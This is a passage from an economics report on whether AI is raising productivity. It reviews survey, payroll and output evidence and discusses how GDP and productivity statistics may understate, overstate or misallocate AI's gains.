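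These executives are better informed than most survey respondents. They know whether their company has bought an AI system and how many people it employs, and their earlier predictions of its sales have been fairly accurate. Central banks or universities run the panels and check who is answering.

Executives are much less able to notice a small gain in productivity. Sales per employee change with the weather, the economy and the loss of a big customer, so an executive could easily miss a gain of half a percent. If every company that reported no effect had in fact gained 0.5 percent, the average gain would be about 0.7 percent instead of 0.29 percent. Overestimates are just as possible, since an executive who has paid for an AI system may credit it with sales that would have come anyway.

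Employees' answers suggest a larger effect. In a related survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about 3,000 US workers reported using AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If people get 1.4 times as much done in those hours, which is within the range from field trials, they would do an extra 0.7 hours' worth of work, or nearly 2 percent of a 40-hour week. That is about six times the gain that executives report. Some of the difference may be gains that executives don't notice, and some may be saved time that never became extra output.

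A low average can also hide large gains at a few companies. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, divides companies into three groups. In the first, productivity has fallen because staff spend their time working out how to use AI. The second, which includes most companies, doesn't yet use AI on a large scale. The third, perhaps 10 percent of companies, has learned to use it well and gained a great deal. Furman's grouping is a rough judgement, but it fits the executives' answers.

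An Atlanta Fed working paper published in March 2026 also found gains in companies' labour productivity, which varied by sector, according to TechInformed. It predicted that the gains would strengthen during 2026, especially in finance and highly skilled services. *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (Batten, 2026) reports tentative signs of a link between AI use and productivity in industry data from the United States and Britain.

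The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, the regular calls in which listed companies present their results to investors. It adds that the effects aren't clear in aggregate data. The calls are weak evidence of actual gains, because executives who have spent heavily on AI want shareholders to believe the money is paying off.

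Companies can report effects on employment more easily, and so far few have reported any. In the Census Bureau's survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 2.3 percent of companies said AI had increased their total employment and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it. Tabarrok notes that the answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer companies used AI.

### Danish payroll records

Official records of pay and hours avoid the problem of people misjudging AI's effects. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked such records to a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. The survey covered their use of chatbots and what their employers did to encourage it.

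Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT appeared for workers who used chatbots and similar workers who didn't. They found no difference between the groups as of December 2024, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day and of workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

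The chatbots may still have raised output. The study's company accounts ended in 2022, so they couldn't show whether the workplaces produced more. Workers also often receive less than the full value of what they add. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average time saving at 3 percent. If employers passed on half of that in higher wages, pay would rise by 1.5 percent, which is too little for the later version to rule out.

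Eighty-five percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. Their recorded hours did not fall, so they probably got some extra work done, but nobody has measured its value. AI created some of that work, such as checking a chatbot's answers or writing rules for its use. About 17 percent of users had taken on such new tasks where employers encouraged chatbots, compared with 8 percent where employers did nothing.

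The results are two years old and predate most AI agents, but they are still the best evidence that AI can become common in an occupation without visibly affecting pay or hours.

### Why speed matters

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, as Korinek and colleagues assume AI will. The same eventual gain can add very different amounts to annual growth, depending on how long the spread takes.

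Suppose AI would raise output by 5 percent if everyone who could benefit from it used it, and the gain is proportional to the share of those people who do. That share rises from 10 to 90 percent over five years in one country and over twenty-five years in another. The table divides each period into five equal stages, which last one year in the first country and five years in the second.

| Stage | Share using AI at the end of the stage | Extra growth, points a year: five-year spread | Extra growth, points a year: twenty-five-year spread |
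|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 39% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 61% | 1.08 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 79% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.56 | 0.11 |

Both countries gain 4 percent over the whole period. If they were already growing by 2 percent a year, growth would reach about 3.1 percent in the fast country in the middle year, but would never exceed about 2.2 percent in the slow one.

### Electric motors and computers

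The best-known case of slow diffusion is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove machines in US factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

Factory owners had good reasons to delay the full switch to electric power. In older factories, a steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to every machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop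 one machine without stopping the rest. Making these changes often meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon one that still worked.

Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade. David linked roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors within factories. The faster growth came about forty years after Edison's power station opened.

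Computers followed a similar pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US labour productivity growth accelerated eight years later, in 1995. From then until the boom ended in 2004, productivity grew by nearly 3.0 percent a year, about twice the rate of the 2010s, according to the Economic Innovation Group paper. After those nine years, productivity was about 14 percent higher than it would have been with growth of 1.5 percent a year.

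These cases show that a technology can be widely used for a long time while its measured effect stays small. One reason is that companies first have to spend money on training and reorganisation, which official statistics largely miss. The cases don't support the argument, often based on them, that weak results today are a sign of large gains later. Major and minor technologies can both have little effect on output for their first few years, and the early figures look the same.

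### Will AI spread faster?

So far AI has spread much faster than the electric motor did. If the share of companies using it follows an S-curve towards 100 percent, the rise from 17 to 25 percent in the past year implies that the climb from 10 to 90 percent will take about nine years. The growth in the share of workers who use generative AI implies about eleven. These estimates are very uncertain this early, partly because nobody knows where the curve will level off. If only 60 percent of companies ever use AI, the same data imply that adoption will get most of the way to that level in about eight years.

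Adoption has been fast partly because people can start without new equipment or their employer's help. About 40 percent of the Danish workers whose employers neither encouraged nor provided chatbots had used one at work. Better models also reach existing users almost immediately, whereas a factory owner had to buy each new motor. Models are becoming cheaper to run, too. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year.

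Experience with AI also seems to encourage further use. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used it for longer applied it to more of their tasks. This could partly be because the keenest people started first. But workers whose jobs include tasks that suit AI were also more likely to use it for their other tasks, which suggests that people learn on easier tasks and then try harder ones.

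Employers can speed up adoption. At the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided their own versions and trained workers to use them, 93 percent of workers had used one and 28 percent used one every day. About 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. These workplaces may have had more to gain from chatbots in the first place, so others might not get the same results by copying them.

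In the Census Bureau's survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 56 percent of companies did not plan to use AI in the next six months. The most common reason was that AI was "not applicable" to their business, followed by not knowing what it could do, according to the NC Department of Commerce. Lower prices won't persuade a cleaning company that doesn't know what it would use AI for. Better information might, though the company might also be right that it has no use for AI.

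Companies have become fairly good at predicting their AI use in the short term. In late 2025, slightly more than 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did so in the second quarter of 2026, according to US Bureau of Economic Analysis research described by TechInformed. In 2023 they were too optimistic, expecting the share of companies using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, when it grew by 14 percent.

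Reorganising around AI is the closest parallel to reorganising factories around the electric motor, but most companies that use AI have made no operational changes to support it. Those that have mainly developed new workflows and trained existing staff. Reorganising should take less time than it did with electricity because AI doesn't usually require a new building. But a hospital or bank may still have to change its rules on privacy and legal responsibility before AI can do more than draft documents.

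AI use would have to grow faster than it has recently to add several percent to GDP by 2030. In the substantial scenario by Korinek and colleagues, the share of work that people do with AI grows by about 85 percent a year, from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 12 percent at the start of 2030. The share of companies using AI grew by about 45 percent in the past year, and the share of workers using it has grown by about 28 percent a year since late 2024. If the share of work done with AI grew at those rates, it would reach only 3 to 5 percent by 2030, close to the modest scenario. For it to rise further, existing users would have to use AI for much more of their work, which they may already be starting to do with agents.

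## What productivity statistics miss or misplace

If AI raises output by a few percent, the official figures may show a smaller or larger increase. Statisticians build these figures from company accounts, payrolls and price surveys, which leave out some of what people produce and lead statisticians to assign some of it to the wrong industry.

Statistics that understate growth can still show the full gain from AI if the size of the error stays the same. Suppose AI raises true growth from 2 to 2.3 percent a year. If statisticians miss half a percentage point of growth every year, they record a rise from 1.5 to 1.8 percent, which is the full 0.3-point gain. The gain disappears from the figures only if the error grows from 0.5 to 0.8 points at the same time. Whether AI makes the error larger therefore matters more than whether the statistics overstate or understate growth.

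### Public services valued at cost

Public schools don't sell their lessons, so the lessons have no market price. US statisticians instead value government output at its cost, which is the sum of employees' pay, the wear on buildings and equipment, and the goods and services the government buys (Bureau of Economic Analysis handbook, 2019). If a teacher plans a better lesson with AI and the pupils learn more, recorded output stays the same because the teacher's pay hasn't changed.

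Saving time can even lower a school's recorded output. Suppose a school employs 20 teaching assistants at $50,000 each, and AI takes over enough of the record-keeping that the school needs only 18. The pupils learn as much as before, but the school's recorded output falls by $100,000. If the other two assistants take jobs producing $100,000 of other services, GDP only returns to its original level, even though the country now has those extra services and the same schooling.

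The method can also overstate output. A school that spends $30,000 on AI software nobody uses adds $30,000 to recorded government output.

These errors are small relative to the whole economy. Government makes up about 11 percent of US GDP, so if AI made public employees 5 percent more productive over ten years, GDP would understate output by about half a percent.

*Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes government, non-profits and the paid employees of private households from the main US labour productivity series, because cost-based figures for them assume almost no change in productivity. The series covers only about three quarters of GDP. It leaves out public schools, non-profit nurseries and family nannies, so slow progress in their work can hold back GDP but not the headline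 productivity figure.

### How the UK measures a better lesson

The UK has gone much further in measuring what public services achieve. The Office for National Statistics counts pupils, weights each type of school by its costs, and adjusts the total for exam results and for how happy 10- to 15-year-olds say they are with school and schoolwork. It adjusts hospital treatment for how much patients' health improves and how many years they are likely to benefit. If an AI tutor helped pupils do better in their exams, measured education output would rise even if the school's costs stayed the same.

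The results can also show productivity falling. The ONS reported that UK public services became 1.4 percent more productive in 2023 but were still about 4.1 percent less productive than in 2019. The American method assumes that productivity hardly changes, so it would have shown neither the fall nor the partial recovery.

ONS still has no independent measure for about a third of UK public service output, and it assumes zero productivity growth there. All police output was in this group until March 2026, when ONS introduced a direct measure for about 54 percent of it, mostly the investigation of crimes. The measure counts closed cases and gives more weight to those that usually take more work. If AI cut the paperwork and officers closed more cases, the gain would appear in the statistics. But if AI prevented burglaries, there would be fewer cases to close, and this part of measured police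 output would fall.

Exam results are an imperfect guide to what a school has achieved. The Productivity Institute warns that they also depend on pupils' homes, motivation and mental health, so statisticians may give schools too much credit. A pupil who learns algebra from a chatbot at home would make the school look more productive. Grades can also rise without extra learning. When teachers set grades during the pandemic, the ONS worried about grade inflation and relied on a separate national test instead. Coursework that pupils write with AI could also inflate grades.

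UK GDP may not yet include all of these improvements. ONS publishes its public service productivity figures separately and plans to add the quality adjustments to the national accounts. The annual figures also take about two years to produce, so they will be of little help in spotting an AI gain early.

### Better products and the wrong prices

If a product gets better and its price stays the same, buyers get more for their money, so the deflator should fall. When statisticians miss the improvement, they understate real growth.

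Price indexes also tend to add new products late. Mobile phones and video recorders entered the US consumer price index about a decade after they first went on sale, according to Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* By then their prices had fallen by about 80 percent, a decline the index missed. In the 1990s the Boskin Commission, a group of economists who reviewed the index, estimated that it overstated inflation by at least half a percentage point a year because it overlooked new goods and improvements in quality.

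AI services improve much faster than most products. Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month both this year and next, but does twice as much useful work next year. The price of a given amount of work has halved, but a simple price index would show no change. If households spent 0.1 percent of GDP on such subscriptions, measured real GDP growth that year would be too low by 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points. That is a large error for such a small product, but it would continue only as long as the subscriptions kept improving at that pace.

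When a business buys the AI service, the same mistake can credit the gain to the wrong industry without changing total output. Say a law firm sells $100 of advice and uses $10 of AI services to produce it. Statisticians record $10 of output for the AI company and $90 of value added for the law firm. If the AI did twice as much work as they thought, the correct real figures are $20 and $80, so the law firm was credited with progress that the AI company made. Byrne and colleagues describe the same effect with microprocessors, which other manufacturers build into their products. The error affects GDP only through foreign trade, for example when a US company sells AI services abroad.

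A more serious problem arises if AI changes how much work a service takes and the price index measures the wrong thing. For example, a lawyer who charges $300 an hour might need ten hours to draft a contract. If AI cuts that to five hours, the client pays $1,500 instead of $3,000.

| What the price index follows | Recorded change in price | Recorded real output | Recorded output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
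| The price of a contract | Falls by half | Unchanged | Doubles |
| The lawyer's hourly rate | None | Falls by half | Unchanged |

The second index misses the entire gain, and the amount it misses grows as lawyers draft more contracts with AI. The same can happen with any service sold by the hour, including consulting, accounting and some programming. The problem is smaller if the firm keeps charging $3,000 per contract, because its revenue per hour then doubles and even the second index shows the gain.

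Deflators can also make growth look too fast. If a bank keeps its fees the same but replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot that solves fewer problems, the statistics may show higher productivity even though part of the saving comes from worse service. US statisticians also missed some of the fall in import prices when production moved to cheaper countries, so they underestimated how much the country was importing. Byrne and colleagues estimate that this added about 0.1 percentage points a year to measured growth from 1995 to 2004.

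An error in the deflator for software or equipment affects TFP much less than it affects labour productivity. Byrne and colleagues tested the effect of assuming that US software prices fell 5 percent a year faster after 2004 than the official index showed. Labour productivity growth rose by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, and TFP growth hardly changed. Companies would have produced more software than the figures showed, but they would also have used more of it, so the extra output came with extra capital.

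### Free chatbots and unpaid work

A free chatbot can help someone write a job application, understand a diagnosis or plan a week of meals, but GDP doesn't count that help as household consumption. If advertising pays for the chatbot, statisticians treat its output as a service to the advertisers. If investors cover the losses, the free use generates no recorded sales.

Consumer surplus is the value that users get beyond what they pay. Someone who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot but gets it free has a surplus of $30 a month. In a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024. They asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up these tools for a month.

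That is about a third of a percent of GDP. Nearly all of it had built up in the two years since ChatGPT appeared, so it was growing by roughly 0.15 percentage points of GDP a year, half the yearly gain if AI raised output by 3 percent over a decade. But people's answers about giving something up for a month can be unreliable, especially when they are still getting used to the product.

Adding the consumer surplus from free services to GDP would change what GDP measures, because GDP also leaves out the surplus from goods such as tap water and antibiotics, for which people would pay far more than they do. Real GDP values extra consumption at its price, so more use of an existing free service adds nothing. A new service is different in principle, because it makes people better off from the day it appears, even if it is free. Statisticians could estimate that gain from the highest price anyone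 would have paid, but they rarely have the data.

Economists have tried more modest ways of including free services in GDP. One is to treat watching advertisements as a payment in kind, with households supplying their attention in return for entertainment and information. Applied to television, newspapers and websites, this approach raises the level of US GDP by about 0.5 percent, according to research that Byrne and colleagues cite. It has almost no effect on growth, because advertising has been a small and fairly stable share of the economy. The approach values a free service at its production cost, so it would capture little of the $97 billion.

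Free services can even reduce GDP. If a family uses a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $200 for a tax return, recorded output falls by $200 until the accountant finds other work. The family has lost nothing and can spend the money on something else. Byrne and colleagues give earlier examples, such as tax software and free messaging apps that replaced paid calls.

This boundary matters especially for childcare and cleaning, because people do so much of both without pay. Suppose AI lets an office worker finish at three instead of six and collect a child early from nursery. If the worker produces as much as before and the nursery charges for fewer hours, GDP falls by the lost fees, although the child gets the same number of hours of care. Conversely, when a parent returns to work and pays a nursery, GDP rises by both the salary and the fees, with nothing subtracted for the unpaid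 care that has stopped.

### The productivity J-curve

Companies often have to redesign their work before they can get much out of a new technology. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this preparation can make recorded productivity too low at first and too high later. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, like the letter J.

Suppose a company's staff work 1,000 hours a year and produce one unit of output an hour. One year they spend 50 of those hours working out how to use AI, rewriting procedures and training one another. They produce 950 units to sell, plus a better way of working worth at least the 50 units they gave up. True output is therefore at least 1,000, but only the 950 units appear in the accounts. The next year everyone returns to ordinary work, and the new procedures raise output to 1,060.

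| Year | Hours of redesign | True output | Recorded output | True growth | Recorded growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | – |
| Redesign | 50 | 1,000 | 950 | 0% | −5% |
| Afterwards | 0 | 1,060 | 1,060 | +6% | +11.6% |

Recorded growth is 5 percentage points too low in the second year and 5.6 points too high in the third. Over the two years together, the recorded rise in output is correct, at 6 percent.

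Official statistics still overstate the rise in TFP. The new procedures are a kind of capital, like a machine, and part of the extra output is the return on the 50 hours that went into them. Suppose a machine that cost as much would normally add 10 units of output a year. Then capital deepening accounts for 10 of the 60 extra units, and TFP has risen by 5 percent. Because the statistics don't record the new capital, they show TFP rising by the full 6 percent.

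Sytsma, an economist at the US research organisation RAND, gives a larger example in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025). When one company spends $100 million on a factory, statisticians record an investment. When another spends the same amount on developing its own AI model, redesigning its processes and retraining its staff, they treat much of it as an ordinary running cost.

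If the company in the table spent 50 hours on redesign every year, its recorded output would always be about 5 percent too low, but its recorded growth would be right. Research and development is close to this case. In their 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hidden investment connected with it had almost no net effect on measured TFP, because companies had been spending on research at a steady rate for decades. But investment in software kept growing quickly, so measured TFP growth was too low. Investment in computer hardware had slowed, so recorded growth in 2016 was slightly too high.

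Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate in their revised working paper that, after adjusting for hidden investment, US TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 4 percent in thirteen years, or 0.3 percentage points a year. A 3 percent AI productivity gain spread over a decade would add the same amount each year.

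These figures depend on share prices, since nobody can observe hidden investment directly. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to unrecorded assets. An earlier study found that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with about $12 of market value, and the 2018 paper assumed $10 for most of its software and hardware results. But investors may also pay more for a company because it faces little competition, or because they are too optimistic. In the paper's estimates, the value that investors attach to a dollar of research varies a great deal from year to year. The method would be hard to trust during a boom in AI shares.

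### Could a J-curve be hiding AI's gains now?

The 2018 working paper was an early attempt to answer this for AI. Annual US GDP growth had slowed by 0.55 percentage points, which was worth $107 billion in 2017. Companies' measurable investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion a year. Explaining the whole shortfall would have required another $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured investment for each measured dollar. The paper considered this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years. The later version described AI's effects on measured productivity as "small but growing".

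The same reasoning gives a rough test for today. For hidden investment to reduce recorded growth by 0.3 points a year, it would have to rise every year by 0.3 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion in today's US economy. After five years it would amount to 1.5 percent of GDP. If all of it were staff time and labour received 60 percent of income, the average worker would then be spending about an hour of a 40-hour week learning to use AI and redesigning work around it.

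An hour a week is possible, so a J-curve could hide a modest AI gain for several years. But most companies that use AI say they have made no operational changes to support it, which suggests they are investing much less than that so far. Syverson writes in the August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group that earlier technologies may have depressed recorded productivity for well over a decade, and that it is too early to say where AI is on its curve.

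Companies that spend heavily on a technology that never pays off produce the same early dip in productivity as a J-curve, so weak productivity figures are not evidence of one. To test for a J-curve, economists would need independent evidence of the investment, such as records of the hours staff spend on training and reorganisation.

### New rules for data and AI

The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for national accounts, counts some AI spending as investment that was previously hidden. It treats data as an asset when a company produces it and uses it for more than a year. A retailer that pays staff to assemble and maintain a database of its customers' purchases would therefore be investing, just as if it built a warehouse. The new edition also lists AI as a separate item within software.

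Listing AI separately will mainly make spending on it easier to see. It won't raise GDP by itself, because software already counts as investment, as it has in the United States since 1999. Counting data as investment will raise the level of GDP, but it will raise growth only if investment in data grows faster than the rest of the economy. If that investment made up 1 percent of GDP and grew by 7 percent a year while everything else grew by 2 percent, it would add about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth.

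Statisticians will have to value most data at what it costs to produce, since companies rarely sell it. This creates the same problem as valuing public schooling at cost. If AI lets a company build the same database with half the staff, recorded investment in data may fall.

The rules still treat staff training and the redesign of work as running costs, so the J-curve will remain. Countries need years to change their accounts, and many aim to do so around 2029 or 2030. They will then have to recalculate earlier years in the same way, or the new definition will look like a sudden rise in output.

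### The debate over the last slowdown

Khanna (2026) reports in *Now you see it, now you don't* that the Nobel laureate economist Michael Spence thinks AI may bring the biggest economic transformation in history and barely show up in statistics. Economists had a similar argument about smartphones and the internet. US labour productivity grew 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015, just as these technologies were spreading. Some suspected that growth hadn't really slowed and that the statistics were missing the new products.

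Syverson calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing to explain the productivity slowdown. Without the slowdown, US GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, which is 15 percent of GDP, or $8,400 per person. GDP already left out some value in 2004, so the uncounted value would have to have grown by the full $8,400 per person since then.

Syverson (2017), the published version of the same research, reports four tests of whether this was possible. One compared productivity growth across countries. If the statistics were missing digital products, the measured slowdown should have been largest in the countries with the most of them. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries with suitable data, but it slowed no more in those where people used or produced more digital technology.

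Another test was to estimate what the internet was worth to its users. Several studies of broadband implied a consumer surplus of between $17 billion and $132 billion in 2015, at most 5 percent of the missing output. A much more generous method, which also counted the value of the time people spent online, gave an increase of $842 billion since 2004, still less than a third of the missing output.

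Syverson then found that real value added in the industries that make computers, software and digital services had grown by 64 percent in eleven years. It would have had to grow almost fivefold to account for the missing $2.7 trillion.

The last test compared total US income with total US output, which should be equal. If companies were paying staff to make things they then gave away, recorded income would rise above recorded output. Recorded income was higher after 2004, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP. But the gap had opened in 1998, when productivity was booming, and it came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

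Byrne and colleagues tried to correct the errors directly. They used better price indexes for computers and communications equipment, then made rougher corrections for software and specialised equipment, and then added investment in intangibles such as training and organisation.

| US business sector, labour productivity growth (% a year) | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
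| Better prices for computers and communications equipment | 3.53 | 1.57 | 1.96 |
| Also software and specialised equipment | 3.64 | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| Also intangible investment | 3.75 | 1.62 | 2.13 |

All three corrected versions show faster growth than the official figures both before and after 2004, but the difference is greater before 2004, so the corrections make the slowdown larger. One reason the difference shrank is that the United States had stopped making most of its own computers and communications equipment. These products fell from 2.9 percent of business value added in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2014, so errors in their prices had less effect on GDP.

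Productivity growth had also slowed in industries whose output is fairly easy to measure, such as manufacturing, shops and utilities. Growing errors in measuring the output of health care or consulting could not explain that slowdown.

### Does the argument apply to AI?

The tests were convincing because the missing output was so large. A 3 percent gain from AI is a fifth of the 15 percent that Syverson was looking for, and past measurement errors have easily been that large. The corrections by Byrne and colleagues raise growth by 0.2 to 0.5 points a year, and the J-curve estimates raise it by about 0.3 points a year for 2004 to 2017. The earlier debate therefore gives good reason to doubt that the statistics are missing an AI boom, but much less reason to doubt that they could miss a modest gain.

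AI's gains may also fall in the industries that statisticians find hardest to measure. Finance, law and consulting use AI heavily, and Byrne and colleagues class all three as poorly measured. In the official figures, TFP in the poorly measured group hardly grew between 1987 and 2013, while it grew by about 2 percent a year in the rest of the business sector. If AI brings rapid progress to these hard-to-measure industries, the error in total growth will increase.

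Syverson's industry test can be used to estimate how large that error would have to be. If a 3 percent gain in GDP came only from information, finance and professional services, those sectors would have to produce about 13 percent more. For the statistics to miss all of that gain over ten years, they would have to understate the sectors' growth by about 1.2 percentage points a year. That error would be serious, but far smaller than the one implied by the fivefold growth that the earlier theory needed. Price indexes that follow hourly rates could produce an error of this kind if AI greatly reduced the hours needed for each contract or audit.

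The statistics are less likely to miss a gain spread across the whole economy. A warehouse that ships more parcels with the same staff will show higher productivity, even if nobody can measure the quality of the AI that plans its routes. Economists can repeat the check that Byrne and colleagues made on the earlier slowdown by seeing whether productivity growth has picked up in shops, factories and transport companies that use AI. If it has, a flat figure for law or consulting would look more like a measurement problem.

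## What output data show since 2022

US labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. After a little over four years at the faster rate, an hour of work produces about 3 percent more than it would have at the earlier rate. The official figures already include a gain as large as many forecasts of AI's effect, but it is difficult to work out how much of that gain came from AI.

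The businesses in this series produce about 76 percent of GDP. If government, non-profits and households gained nothing, the extra 3 percent would raise GDP by about 2.3 percent.

### A pickup that began before ChatGPT

Syverson measures productivity growth from mid-2022 because the pandemic distorted earlier figures. Productivity jumped in 2020 and later fell back. The Economic Innovation Group paper attributes most of this swing to changes in who was working and how intensively firms used their staff and equipment. When restaurants closed, for example, the loss of many jobs with low output per hour raised the average.

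Growth can look stronger than it is when measured from a low point, so it helps to measure from before the pandemic too. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity grew by 2.1 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. That puts productivity about 4 percent above its 2007–2019 trend.

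Together, the two growth rates imply that productivity rose by roughly 1.9 percent a year between the end of 2019 and mid-2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so growth had already risen before anyone could use it at work. One possible cause, Syverson suggests, is that Americans changed jobs and started businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased.

The pickup may also be partly a return to normal. US productivity growth has averaged 2.1 percent a year since 1947, the same rate as since the end of 2019, and was unusually slow in the 2010s.

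Productivity growth hasn't steadily accelerated as AI has spread. Business productivity rose by 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives a first estimate of close to 2 percent for the year to the third quarter of 2026. The bureau raised that estimate to 2.4 percent in December, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

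The same revision raised annualised productivity growth for the third quarter from 3.6 to 4.9 percent, largely because output had grown faster than the first GDP estimate showed. In the broader business sector, which includes farms, productivity fell at a rate of 1.0 percent in early 2025, rose at 5.2 percent in the third quarter, and slowed to 0.6 percent growth by early 2026. AI use can't have risen and fallen that way, so the third-quarter figure shouldn't be read as a sign of a boom.

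### How much came from more equipment

TFP growth leaves out the part of labour productivity growth that comes from giving each worker more equipment. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives both measures.

| US private nonfarm businesses, growth (% a year) | Labour productivity | Capital per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
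| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2024 alone | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 2025 alone | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Labour productivity grew 0.7 percentage points a year faster in 2019–25 than in 2007–19. Faster growth in total factor productivity accounts for 0.4 points of that, and extra capital and skills for the rest. By 2025, businesses were producing about 2.4 percent more from the same workers and equipment than they would have if total factor productivity had kept growing at its old rate.

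TFP can rise without better technology. A restaurant that fills more tables with the same waiters and kitchen has higher TFP, but it may just be having a busy year. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco try to remove such effects by adjusting TFP for how hard firms use their workers and machines, as the economics newsletter The Overshoot explains.

Over the past three years, labour productivity gains kept the US economy growing with almost no growth in employment, while the bank's TFP index rose only modestly (Abdelrahman and Foerster, 2026). Their paper, *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, uses a model in which the economy switches between periods of slow and fast growth, and finds no strong evidence yet that it has entered a fast period.

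They are still cautiously optimistic because the early stages of the 1990s boom produced similarly mixed signals. Economists recognised that boom only once it was well under way. The parallel is a reason to keep watching the figures, but there must also have been many times when no boom followed mixed signals.

Fortune (2026) suggests that capital deepening could explain the gap between the two measures, and compares an employee who gets an AI tool to a construction worker who trades a shovel for an excavator. The comparison is a little misleading because an excavator is capital, while companies usually buy access to a chatbot as a service. If the chatbot raises the value of their output by more than it costs, the gain appears in TFP.

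Data centres count as capital, but they had little effect on these figures up to 2025. Total capital input grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, the same as in 2023 and 2024. Computers and other information-processing equipment added 0.3 percentage points to capital input growth in 2024, down from 0.5 points in 2019. The 2025 estimate is preliminary and uses only six broad types of capital, so BLS may revise it. Unless the revision is large, the data-centre boom can't be the main reason productivity grew faster between 2019 and 2025.

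### Building data centres and using them

A data centre adds to GDP while companies are building it, even if nobody ever uses the AI it runs. Suppose one costs $100 million, with $40 million going to US suppliers for construction and equipment and $60 million to imported servers. Investment rises by $100 million, but that figure includes $60 million of foreign output, which statisticians subtract as imports, so GDP rises by $40 million.

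Estimates of AI's share of US growth can be much too high if they don't subtract imports. In the best-known example, Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that spending on data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Subtracting imports would lower that share to 45 percent if half of the additional spending went on imported equipment, or to about 23 percent if three quarters did.

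The 90 percent share also depends on how weak the rest of the economy was. If AI spending adds 1 percentage point to growth, its share is 50 percent when GDP grows by 2 percent, but 100 percent when a slump elsewhere cuts growth to 1 percent. Business output shrank at an annual rate of 1.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, so this was an unusual half-year for calculating AI's share.

A later estimate by the forecasting company Oxford Economics put AI's share of US growth much lower, at about a third, according to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The article describes three ways AI adds to growth: technology companies' spending on computing, the construction of data centres, and extra spending by households whose shares have risen in value. None of these requires workers to become more productive. Because households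 also buy imported goods, this figure would need a different adjustment from Furman's.

Subtracting imports still doesn't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI, because electricians and builders who work on data centres might otherwise have built houses or factories. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan Chase, makes this objection in the same article: "You can't just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged."

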